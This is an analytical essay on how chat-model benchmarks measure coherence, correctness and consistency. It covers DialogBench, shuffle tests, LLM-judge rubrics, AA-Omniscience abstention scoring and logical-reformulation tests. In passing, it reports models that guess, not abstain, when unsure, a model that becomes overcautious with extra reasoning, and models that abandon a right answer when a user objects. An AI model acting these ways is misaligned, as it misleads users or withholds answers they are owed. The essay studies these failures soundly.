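Finally, the team filtered the items with GPT-4. They gave it each dialogue with its question, options and labelled answer, and asked it to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". They removed the items it marked incorrect, on average 10.08% of the total. The finished tasks have 709 to 931 items each.

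### An item about Hawaii

DialogBench illustrates slot filling with a June conversation between two people about their summer holidays. One plans to leave for Hawaii on July 15th, and the other mentions going to a mountain village in Arizona at the end of the month. The question is when the speaker left for Hawaii, and the options are July 15th, mid-September, early August and late June.

To answer, a model has to find a date in the conversation and connect it to the right trip. "Late June" is a good wrong answer because that is when the other person is travelling. The other two options are much weaker. The prompt required GPT-4 to take every option from the dialogue, but nobody mentions August or September, so a model could rule out half the options just by checking which dates come up. The correct date also appears in the dialogue word for word. DialogBench's prompt for intent classification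 forbids correct answers copied from the dialogue because they would make the questions too easy, but there is no such rule for slot filling, where the answer is a detail from the text.

The item tests reading comprehension, which is part of what "closed-scenario correctness" is meant to cover. It doesn't test whether the model makes true statements of its own.

DialogBench presents the dialogue to chat models as their own chat history, with one speaker as the user and the other as the model. In this item the traveller's lines belong to the model, so it has to recall something it apparently said a few turns earlier. Another designer might therefore have filed the question under consistency.

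### The 2023 results

Ou and colleagues tested thirteen pre-trained models, which had learned only to predict text, and thirteen instruction-tuned models, which had been trained further on how to respond to requests. For comparison, three experts answered 50 items from each task, and an item counted as correct if at least two of them got it right. The overall score is the unweighted average of the twelve task accuracies, so a dimension with more tasks counts for more. All the models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

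| | English, overall (%) | Chinese, overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three experts | 92.50 | 93.33 |
| GPT-4 | 86.06 | 81.54 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 78.08 | 70.42 |
| Best open instruction-tuned model (Baichuan2-13B-Chat) | 68.85 | 66.44 |
| Best pre-trained model (LLaMA2-70B in English, Baichuan2-13B in Chinese) | 59.42 | 54.43 |

GPT-4's English scores ranged from 96.09% on slot filling to 73.87% on emotion detection. Its results varied a lot even within consistency, where it scored 92.41% on summarization, almost 19 points more than on emotion detection.

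The human baseline is hard to interpret because it is a majority vote of three experts, which is usually more accurate than a single expert. If the experts made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 83% of the time for the panel to reach 92.5%, and GPT-4 would then have beaten the typical expert. But experts tend to get the same confusing items wrong, so their individual accuracy is probably higher than 83%. With 50 items per task, one item also changes the panel's score by two points, so GPT-4's 84.47% for offensive detection in English is indistinguishable from the panel's 86%.

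The panel's answers also give some evidence about the answer key. Offensive detection has only two options, so when the panel was wrong, at least two of the three experts normally chose the opposite of GPT-4's answer. The panel was wrong on 7 of the 50 English items and 8 of the 50 Chinese ones. Either the experts missed some subtle insults or a fair number of the labels are debatable.

Ou and colleagues conclude that training a model as an assistant can weaken its perception of emotions. The average English score for emotion detection was 56.81% for pre-trained models and 45.61% for instruction-tuned ones, although tuning improved most other scores. Qwen-7B's score fell from 56.67% to 20.27% after tuning.

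However, the two groups took the test in different ways. An instruction-tuned model saw all the options and had to name a letter, and the team counted an answer without one as wrong. A pre-trained model never had to name a letter. Instead, the team placed the text of each option after the question and calculated its perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text. For an option Y made up of |Y| tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂ and so on,

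perplexity(Y) = (∏ 1 / P(yₜ | question and earlier tokens))^(1/|Y|).

A two-token option whose tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of (2 × 8)^(1/2) = 4. The option with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's answer.

The change of procedure, as well as the tuning, could therefore have caused the drop in emotion scores. Qwen's 20.27% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests it had trouble with the format. One tuned model scored only 3.26% for relation classification in Chinese, which is hard to explain unless it often failed to name an option. The difference in procedure also weakens DialogBench's more general finding that instruction tuning makes models more human-like, although failures to name a letter would lower the tuned models' scores and so understate any benefit of tuning.

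On the Chinese items, instruction-tuned models averaged 52.14% on questions about daily life and 56.07% on questions about professional knowledge. Ou and colleagues suspect that developers neglect everyday conversation when they train assistants. They may be right, but GPT-4 wrote different questions for each domain, and nobody checked that the sets were equally difficult.

Unfriendly dialogues had a larger effect. When the team generated Chinese items without the instruction about unfriendly personalities, GPT-4's overall score rose from 81.54% to 85.31%. Its scores on the two coherence tasks rose more sharply, from 79.22% to 89.39% on infilling and from 77.75% to 91.03% on choosing the next reply. Ou and colleagues conclude that unfriendly conversations are harder to follow. The expert panel scored 90% and 94% on the finished versions of these tasks, so most items had a clear answer despite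 the quarrels and "weird" content. Ambiguity alone therefore probably doesn't explain GPT-4's lower scores. A model's coherence score on DialogBench depends a good deal on how many speakers are unfriendly.

### GPT-4 as author, checker and candidate

GPT-4 wrote DialogBench's questions, filtered them, and then scored highest on the benchmark. In the preprint, Ou and colleagues describe a better filter, in which five experts would answer every question and the team would keep those where at least three agreed with the answer key. They defend using GPT-4 instead mainly on the grounds that expert checking would be too slow for a test they hoped to renew often. They assume that GPT-4 can stand in for human checkers and that it should be able to answer any sound question it has written.

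The results contradict the second assumption. GPT-4 wrote the test items and approved the answer to every one in the finished test, yet when it took the Chinese version, it chose a different answer 18% of the time overall and 38% of the time for emotion detection. Approving an answer that is already marked is presumably easier than finding it among four. Faulty keys can't explain most of these errors, because the experts agreed with the key on 94% of the emotion items they saw.

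The filter did raise GPT-4's score on the Chinese items, from 77.27% to 81.54%. Ou and colleagues take this as proof that the discarded items were incorrect. But GPT-4's score would also have risen if the filter had discarded sound questions that GPT-4 misunderstood. The team could have separated the two explanations by asking people to check the discarded items, or by reporting other models' scores with and without the filter.

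Some rough arithmetic shows what the filter removed. Suppose that the unfiltered test consisted of the final items plus the discarded ones, and that about 10.08% of the Chinese items were discarded. If GPT-4 matched the key on a share b of the discarded items, then

77.27 = 0.8992 × 81.54 + 0.1008 × b,

which gives b ≈ 39%. So GPT-4 got most of the discarded items "wrong" when it took the test, but it picked the labelled answer on a substantial minority that it had rejected as a checker.

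Filtering raised GPT-4's score most on offensive detection, the safety task, from 70.88% to 83.15%. To produce that rise, the filter must have removed at least 14.8% of the task's items, even if GPT-4 had answered all the removed items incorrectly. On intent classification, the score rose by only 0.3 points. The safety score therefore depends more than any other on GPT-4's own judgments about which labels are correct.

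The filter alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 came first, because its unfiltered Chinese score of 77.27% is still almost seven points above ChatGPT's score on the filtered items. The effect of using GPT-4 to write the items is harder to estimate. GPT-4 may do better on questions in its own phrasing, and the test can't include kinds of misunderstanding that GPT-4 would not generate. Having several models write items could show whether each does unusually well on its own, but the team reports no such experiment.

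Ou and colleagues also acknowledge that the suite covers only English and Chinese and leaves out some relevant dimensions and tasks. They tested no open instruction-tuned model with more than 20 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power. They warn that companies can change models such as GPT-4 at any time, so scores from different dates may not be comparable.

Being able to renew the questions was a main reason for using GPT-4, but renewing them would also make scores harder to compare. Kwai has published the data and code, so newer models may have seen the questions in training. New questions would solve that problem, but if a newer model wrote them, the difficulty of the test and any advantage for the model that wrote them would change at the same time.

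## What do tasks labelled coherence and correctness test?

A reply can be coherent in three ways. Its sentences can follow from one another, which linguists call local coherence. It can fit the conversation so far. If it is long, its ideas can also come in a sensible order from beginning to end, which linguists call global coherence. A reply can have one of these without the others. If a user asks about train times and gets a well-written paragraph on the history of railways, the sentences connect but the reply doesn't fit the conversation. A long report can move smoothly from each sentence to the next and still never return to the question in its title.

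### Passing a coherence task without coherence

In an example conversation, Ana says her bread came out flat, and Ben asks how old her yeast is. Ana replies, "I bought it four years ago." Ben tells her the yeast has probably died and that she should stir a spoonful into warm water to see whether it foams. A designer could turn this conversation into any of three common coherence tasks, and a model could pass each with a simple trick.

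In the first task, the model chooses the next reply. The designer hides Ben's last message and offers it alongside replies from conversations about flights, football and tax, so the model only has to find the option that mentions yeast. A better wrong option would stay on the topic, such as "Then it's still fresh, so check your oven." To reject this option, the model has to connect Ana's answer with the conclusion, but it also has to know roughly how long yeast lasts.

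In the second, the model fills in a missing turn, here Ben's question about the age of the yeast. Ana's "four years ago" answers a question about time. If only one option asks about time, a model can pick it without using the fact that the bread was flat.

In the third task, the model distinguishes the original conversation from a shuffled copy. If the copy opens with "I bought it four years ago", "it" refers to nothing, so a model can identify the copy from that sentence alone.

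DialogBench uses the first two tasks to test coherence. A designer can check whether a task depends on the conversation by hiding most of it and running the test again. If scores hardly fall, the task didn't need the hidden part.

### The shuffle test

For years, the third task was the most common test of whether a program could recognise coherent text. Barzilay and Lapata introduced it in 2008, and later researchers mostly ran it on Wall Street Journal articles, with each article's sentences shuffled.

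A high score for telling original articles from shuffled ones may not mean that a model can judge coherence. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large, a language model of the time, on this task. After less than ten minutes of training, it got 97.8% right, compared with 93% for the best earlier system. They argue that it had probably learned to spot signs of shuffling instead, and point to earlier work in which better shuffle scores did not make models better at ranking summaries.

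Their first remedy was to ban any training on shuffled text. They used a language model to calculate how probable each version was, and counted the less probable one as shuffled. The medium-sized GPT-2 scored 91.2% on the newspaper articles, but results depended heavily on the kind of text. The smallest GPT-2 scored 92.0% on American bills and only 47.2% on newspaper articles, below the 50% expected from guessing. The large GPT-2 scored higher than the medium one on the bills but 18 points lower on the articles.

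The team then made the test harder by keeping groups of neighbouring sentences together and shuffling the groups. In a text of 20 sentences, the longest they used, shuffling groups of five breaks at most three of the 19 links between neighbouring sentences, so the model has few bad joins to notice. When the test moved from single sentences to groups of five, the medium GPT-2's average score over three kinds of text fell from 94.5% to 77.9%, and its score on stories from Reddit fell to 53.8%. People, tested only on newspaper articles, went from 97.5% to 94%, though they needed more time with larger groups. The model seems to have relied on local links much more than the readers did.

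All these models are long obsolete, and a current one would probably do far better. But the test would still be weak because, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge, coherence depends on many things that shuffling sentences can't measure.

### Testing one feature at a time

*Is Incoherence Surprising?* (Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen, 2021) ran a more targeted test, using pairs of texts that differed in one feature, such as a linking word. It measured a model's average surprisal on the relevant part of each version, which is higher when the model assigns the words lower probability. Average surprisal is the logarithm of the perplexity that DialogBench uses, so the two measures always rank the two versions the same way. A model's score is the share of pairs in which the incoherent version has the higher surprisal, and guessing would give 0.5. The paper tested the smallest GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a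 version of GPT-2 with further training on Reddit conversations.

| Change that should make the text less coherent | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling every turn of a dialogue | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Shuffling every turn but the last, and measuring surprise at the last | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Giving a short story an implausible ending | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Repeating a full noun phrase in a dialogue where the speaker used a pronoun | 0.47 | 0.47 |
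| Having one speaker, instead of two, make a pair of contradictory statements | Not tested | 0.59 |

The models detected a completely shuffled dialogue, but did much worse at judging whether a particular message fitted what came before. The label in the last row is also debatable, because other designers would put self-contradiction under consistency.

Some of the low scores reflect faulty items. When Beyer and colleagues read the dialogues and stories with shuffled openings, they found that the last sentence sometimes still made sense. Some statements labelled as contradictions were compatible, such as a speaker using nursing skills as a volunteer and teaching in a kindergarten. Repeating "the man at the top of the ladder" instead of writing "him" is clumsy but hardly incoherent. Beyer and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to say how far above 0.5 a good reader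 would score.

The models handled linking words better in some senses than in others. When "since" meant "from that time on", GPT-2 scored it above the replacements in 96% of comparisons on average, but in only 78% when it meant "because". (The paper gives 0.66 for the causal sense, apparently because it divides the sum of six scores by seven.) One of the lowest scores, 0.28, came from replacing a causal "as" with "since". But "since" can also mean "because", so many of those changes probably left the text coherent.

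### What recent rubrics count as coherence

Researchers often use an LLM judge to score the coherence of current models' free text from 0 to 100. The score depends on how the judge's prompt defines coherence.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, had to replace their coherence scores for this reason. They were editing models' internal activations to change traits such as flattery and optimism, and wanted to know whether the edits also affected coherence. They first used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, with a prompt from an earlier study. Under its instructions, the top score was reserved for an answer that "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion", yet a completely incorrect answer could still score 100.

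The contradiction mattered because one of the four traits was a tendency to make things up. A quarter of the replies answered questions meant to bring this out, such as a request to describe the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. A judge could justify either a high or a low score for an answer that was fluent but made up.

Razdan and Balamurugan therefore had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rescore 960 saved replies with a corrected prompt. The prompt tells the judge to look for intelligibility, readable grammar, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought, and to ignore factual accuracy and helpfulness. Because they changed the judge and the prompt together, the new scores can't show how much the contradiction had distorted the old ones.

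*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) used a different rubric for ten-turn conversations. That rubric also excludes correctness and helpfulness, but gives much more weight to language quality.

| | Older prompt | Razdan and Balamurugan's correction | Liscio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Matters only if the text isn't valid English | Counts as part of readability | Counts |
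| Vocabulary and natural phrasing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Count |
| Contradictions within a reply | Not mentioned | Count | Count |
| Fit with the question | Counts | Counts | Off-topic replies and non-answers score low |
| False statements | Conflicting instructions | Ignored | Ignored |

Suppose Ben had written, "Yeast is old four year, maybe he is dead. Put spoon in warm water. No foam, buy new." Each step follows from the one before, so his answer would probably score fairly high under the corrected prompt. Liscio and colleagues' rubric lists multiple grammar errors among the signs of a score between 25 and 44. Switching from one rubric to the other could therefore change a model's coherence score a lot, even if its ideas stayed in the same order.

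Liscio and colleagues describe their score as "fluency and relevance" in the main text, which is a more accurate label than coherence.

Both rubrics are better at detecting a breakdown than at comparing models that work. Of Razdan and Balamurugan's 960 replies, 872 received the top score, which left little room for differences. In Liscio and colleagues' study, some edits to the activations of a small Llama model made it repeat itself until it reached the length limit, and its average coherence fell from about 93 to as low as 23. Without such edits, every average for that model and a larger Llama was between 92.4 and 93.1, whatever their instructions. Averaging over ten turns also hides isolated failures, since nine turns at 93 and one at 10 still average about 85. Neither study checked its coherence scores against human ratings.

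### Three senses of correctness

Correctness can mean understanding what someone said, staying true to a supplied text, or being right about the world. For example, a user might paste in a tourist leaflet that correctly gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres but misprints its opening year as 1899 instead of 1889. The user then asks, "What year does the leaflet give for the opening?"

| Reply | Understands the question | True to the leaflet | True of the world |
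|---|---|---|---|
| "It says the tower opened in 1899." | Yes | Yes | No, the tower opened in 1889 |
| "It says the tower opened in 1889." | Yes | No | Right year for the tower, wrong account of the leaflet |
| "It says the tower is 330 metres tall." | No | Yes | Yes |

The best reply would give the leaflet's date and mention the mistake. Few answer keys include such a reply. Only 1899 would count as correct in a task on extracting details from a text, and only 1889 would in a history quiz.

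Slot filling and intent classification, two of DialogBench's correctness tasks, test understanding rather than knowledge of the world. Intent can be ambiguous. "It's cold in here" may be a remark or a request to close the window, but the answer key can contain only one.

Researchers who study hallucination, the confident invention of facts, separate the other two senses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) classifies conflicts with verifiable knowledge as factuality errors and conflicts with the supplied context or instructions as faithfulness errors. It also warns that a factually correct answer can fail an exact-match test only because the answer key omits its wording.

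Some tests of professional work give no credit to an unfaithful answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of legal work with 120 private tasks. A panel of three judges checks each document against a list of requirements, and a document that meets them all still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. Designers can file faithfulness under either correctness or consistency, and some file it under consistency.

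### How to score "I don't know"

A test of factual accuracy needs a rule for scoring "I don't know". If only right answers earn points, as in DialogBench, a model that doesn't know the answer should always guess, because a guess is sometimes right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, guessing is worth p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

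p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 9, which might suit medical advice, the threshold rises to 90%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) sets k to 1. The test, published in November 2025 by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models had no search tools and were told in the prompt that not answering was better than being wrong. Another model graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question, for example, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and a reply saying that the model would have to check a table counts as not attempted.

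The paper reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- Hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions that the model didn't get fully right.
- The Omniscience Index is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions. Partial answers and abstentions neither add nor subtract points.

Accuracy and the index can rank the same models very differently. At launch, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but had a clearly negative index, because it usually guessed when it didn't know. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

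Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for the original questions with an index of 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October 2026 the company introduced a revised test of 3,000 questions, which leaves out those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 67, but the revised scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In the table, figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

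| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Incorrect, of all questions (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, original, November 2025 | 36 | ≈31 | ≈49 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high), original, November 2025 | 39 | ≈49 | 81 | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, original, November 2025 | 16 | ≈22 | 26 | ≈−6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original, 2026 | 67 | ≈24 | ≈73 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, revised, late 2026 | 79 | ≈12 | ≈57 | 67 |

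On the original questions, the newer Claude model gave far more correct answers than Claude 4.1 Opus and fewer wrong ones. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining about 73% of the time, against about 49% for the older model. The index therefore rose because the newer model got more questions right, not because it was more likely to decline when it couldn't answer correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer model, because the questions it still missed were probably harder or more misleading on average.

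A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much either. On the revised test, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that caution can reduce hallucinations but also leave many questions unanswered. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave acceptable answers to the same share of its questions (38.8%), but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of the questions, against almost 59% for Gemma. Three other models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half the questions or more.

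*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so the right response is to decline. Models that often declined these questions also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. A model that declined everything would score well on a test made up only of invented concepts.

Even the index can fail to show a change in behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is only slightly lower, but a user who can't check the answers might much prefer the older model.

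Some evaluators therefore report knowledge and abstention separately. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, plots one against the other. Artificial Analysis also scores them separately in its overall intelligence index, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. The weights still involve a judgement. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly and declines the rest earns 2 + 5 = 7 points, the same as a model that gets 70% right and 30% wrong (7 + 0). On the Omniscience Index, they would score 20 and 40 respectively.

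All these figures come from short questions, and on AA-Omniscience the prompt encourages caution. They are good evidence of what a model can recall and fairly good evidence of whether it can hold back an answer when told to be cautious. They don't show how often it adds a false detail during a long conversation when nobody has told it that "I don't know" is acceptable.

### Where coherence and correctness overlap

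A coherent reply can be false. If Ben had told Ana, "Dried yeast never goes off, so yours is fine. Check your oven instead," his reply would have fitted the conversation, and each sentence would have followed from the last. It should lose points for correctness but not for coherence.

Other errors affect both coherence and correctness. Ben's reply, "You only bought it this morning, so it's fine", contradicts what Ana has just told him. He has misunderstood her, so his reply is incorrect in the first sense and doesn't fit the conversation.

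Facts about the world can matter to coherence too, because readers use them to connect sentences. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a lone ranger who rides off into the sunset and then jumps on his horse. The grammar is fine, and the order seems wrong only because people normally get on a horse before they ride it. A judge who followed an instruction to ignore facts about the world would have no reason to object. A judge therefore needs some of this knowledge to assess coherence, and a model needs similar knowledge to write coherently.

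Designers can limit the overlap between coherence and correctness scores by deducting coherence points for a false statement only when it conflicts with the conversation or makes a step in the reply's reasoning no longer follow. Without this rule, one mistake can lower both scores, and the two will rank models similarly partly because both penalize the same errors.

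## What do tasks labelled consistency test?

Researchers use "consistency" for at least six properties of a chat model's answers, and people who study summaries use it for a seventh. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition. Some authors defined the term to suit their own study, others gave no definition, and some of the definitions contradict each other.

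The table illustrates all seven with the same fact, that 1900 wasn't a leap year. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

| Property | Example of a failure | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction of earlier turns or a persona | The model says 1900 wasn't a leap year, then writes a diary entry for 29 February 1900 | Share of replies that conflict with an earlier statement |
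| Same answer each time | It answers "no" four times and "yes" the fifth time | Share of pairs of answers that match |
| Same answer to a paraphrase | "No" to "Was 1900 a leap year?" but "yes" to "Did 1900 count as a leap year?" | Share of pairs of wordings with matching answers |
| Respect for logic | "No" to "Was 1900 a leap year?" and "no" to "Is it true that 1900 wasn't one?" | Share of sets of linked questions with every answer right |
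| Agreement between making and judging | It offers 1900 as a year that divides by four but isn't a leap year, then rejects its own example | Share of its outputs that it later accepts |
| Holding a right answer under pressure | It switches to "yes" when the user objects that 1900 divides by four | Share of right answers that survive an objection |
| Faithfulness to a source | An article gives 1900 365 days and the model's summary gives it 366 | Share of summaries that the source supports |

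Summarization researchers usually call the last property factual consistency. But *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses almost the same phrase for agreement with the facts in a knowledge base, which is closer to correctness. The answer "1899", which matches the leaflet's misprint of the Eiffel Tower's opening year, would be factually consistent in the first sense but not the second.

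### Contradicting an earlier statement

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treats consistency as a matter of whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences come from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which people played characters described in a few lines. Annotators reduced each line of a character's description to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and the team linked sentences from the conversations to these triples. Under the labelling rules, two sentences with the same triple imply each other, while changing "like" to "dislike", "short" to "tall" or three sisters to four produces a contradiction.

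Their definition of a contradiction is looser than the logical one and includes any two statements that the same character would be unlikely to make, such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both. This is sensible for keeping a chatbot in character, but it makes some labels disputable. The team showed each of 16,500 test pairs to three crowdworkers, and at least two agreed with the automatic label for 12,376 pairs (75%).

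*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) covers contradictions about any subject, not only personal facts. People continued existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. In the resulting test, DECODE, a model must decide whether the last message of a conversation contradicts an earlier one. Three other annotators confirmed every contradiction in the test set.

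The team trained several detectors on this material. One processed the whole conversation at once and classified 97% of the test set correctly. The researchers then deleted the earlier turns that the last message contradicted, so that the right answer became "no contradiction", and the same detector's accuracy fell to 34%. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of message people write when asked for a contradiction. Another detector, which compared the last message with each of the speaker's earlier messages in turn, scored 93% on the original test and 78% on the altered one.

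Even this better detector raised many false alarms in ordinary use. Only 381 of 8,933 messages in the team's conversations between people and chatbots were contradictions. The detector caught 74% of them, or about 280, but only 24% of its flags were right, so it also raised about 900 false alarms. Its average score for each chatbot was more useful because it correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found. A detector like this can therefore help to compare chatbots, even though its flags on single messages are unreliable.

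### Counting matching answers

Repeated questions and paraphrases are easier to score, because a program can compare short answers directly. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, count the pairs of answers that match. Since n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs,

agreement = (number of matching pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Suppose a user asks a model five times how many days February 1900 had, and gets the answers 28, 28, 28, 29 and 28. Six of the ten possible pairs of answers match, so agreement, the share of pairs that match, is 6/10 = 0.6. A second model answers 29 every time, so all ten pairs match and its agreement is 1. The second model gets the higher agreement score even though it is always wrong and the first is right four times out of five.

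Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that behaves like the second model. They tested language models on sentences with a gap, such as "Seinfeld premiered on ___" and "Seinfeld originally aired on ___". The baseline always filled the gap with the most common answer for that type of fact, which gave it 100% agreement and 23.1% accuracy. BERT-large, a leading model of the time, had 61.1% agreement and 48.1% accuracy. *UniArk* (2024), which uses the same formula, also points out that the formula doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

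Elazar and colleagues therefore added a stricter score, which counts a fact as correct only if the model gets it right in every wording. BERT-large scored 29.5%. The baseline's score stayed at 23.1%, because a fixed answer that is right for one wording is right for all of them. That was still higher than RoBERTa-large's 22.5%. Even a strict score is hard to interpret without knowing what a model could get by always giving the same answer.

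Other researchers measure agreement differently, and their numbers aren't interchangeable:

- The share of the most common answer is 0.8 for the five answers about February. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, used this measure when they ran 200 yes-or-no test cases five times each, and the average was 0.923. That sounds close to perfect, but it would be possible even if all five runs had matched in only 62% of the cases.
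- Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, estimate the probability that a model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. A model that answers 29 to one wording and 30 to the other counts as consistent, because both answers are wrong.
- Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, calculates how much a model's accuracy varies between three wordings of a question, averages this over all questions, and takes the negative logarithm. A model that is always wrong has no variation, so its score is infinite.

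Choi's results include a milder case of the same problem. Mistral-7B answered 34% of mathematics questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 74%, but Mistral had the better consistency score (2.73 against 1.92). The comparison is unfair to Llama, though, because Choi used Llama-3.1-8B to select the questions, keeping those it answered reliably in some wordings but not in others.

Novikova and colleagues warn that a high sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, can exaggerate its inconsistency by producing answers it would not normally give.

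### Rewording a question

A larger study of paraphrases found that the weakest models can be among the most consistent. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and tested 34 models on them. Depending on the benchmark, the models gave more than one answer to an average of 15–30% of the questions. Most also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, although the models' ranking hardly changed. The team had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so a model may sometimes have changed its answer because the paraphrase had changed the question's meaning.

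Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate models tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they are barely sensitive to the wording, but say this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are wrong so often.

Their accuracy figures suggest that some of these models may simply have picked the same option number every time. Four of the weakest models have identical scores on all six benchmarks, to two decimal places, and all the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The options stayed in the same order in every paraphrase, so a model that always picked the same number would be perfectly consistent whatever the question was. Shuffling the options between paraphrases would make its answers inconsistent.

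### Keeping to logic

Logical consistency requires that a model's answers to different questions not contradict each other. If a model answers that a statement is true, for example, it should answer that its negation is false.

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests models on 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations. One base question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. A reformulation replaces the rule with its contrapositive, the logically equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Others use a double negative, a passive verb, or a negative question that reverses the right answer. Models must reply "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and they pass a family only if all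 five answers are right.

The table gives results from April 2026 for three OpenAI models, two of them tested with and without extra reasoning. The last two columns show how often a model got both the base question and that column's reformulation right.

| Model | Base question right (%) | All five right (%) | Contrapositive (%) | Passive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 98.7 |
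| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

Requiring all five answers to be right explains only a small part of the gap between 98.9% and 60.3%. A model that answered each question correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in 94.6% of families. GPT-5.4-mini did much worse because the logical reformulations were harder for it than the base questions. Changing to a passive verb made almost no difference, so its difficulty was with extra negatives rather than new wording.

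Because every answer has to be right, a model can't pass by being wrong in the same way each time. But this means the score measures correctness as well as consistency. A model that answered all five questions as if the ground were dry, when it wasn't, would fail the family despite never contradicting itself.

High reasoning raised GPT-5.4's share of families passed from 50% to 94% for nested negatives, but lowered it from 92% to 20% for questions about "all" and "some". On the 250 "all" and "some" questions, the model answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, compared with 5 times without extra reasoning, and all of these answers were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. The key might also be wrong if some questions infer "some" from "all", because in modern logic "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that there are any unicorns. Gu and Chen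 checked the labels by hand, but didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed with them.

### Making something and then judging it

Many AI systems have a model check its own work, which is only useful if the model applies the same standard when it produces the work and when it checks it. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested this with ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. A model had to produce something that met a condition, then judge in a separate request whether its output did. In one of the twelve tests, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answer the rewritten question.

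Blind guessing would produce more agreement on some tests than on others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the scores:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On a yes-or-no test, for example, 75% agreement becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. The models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged it, but only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test. In one failure on another test, a Gemini 2.5 model described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them.

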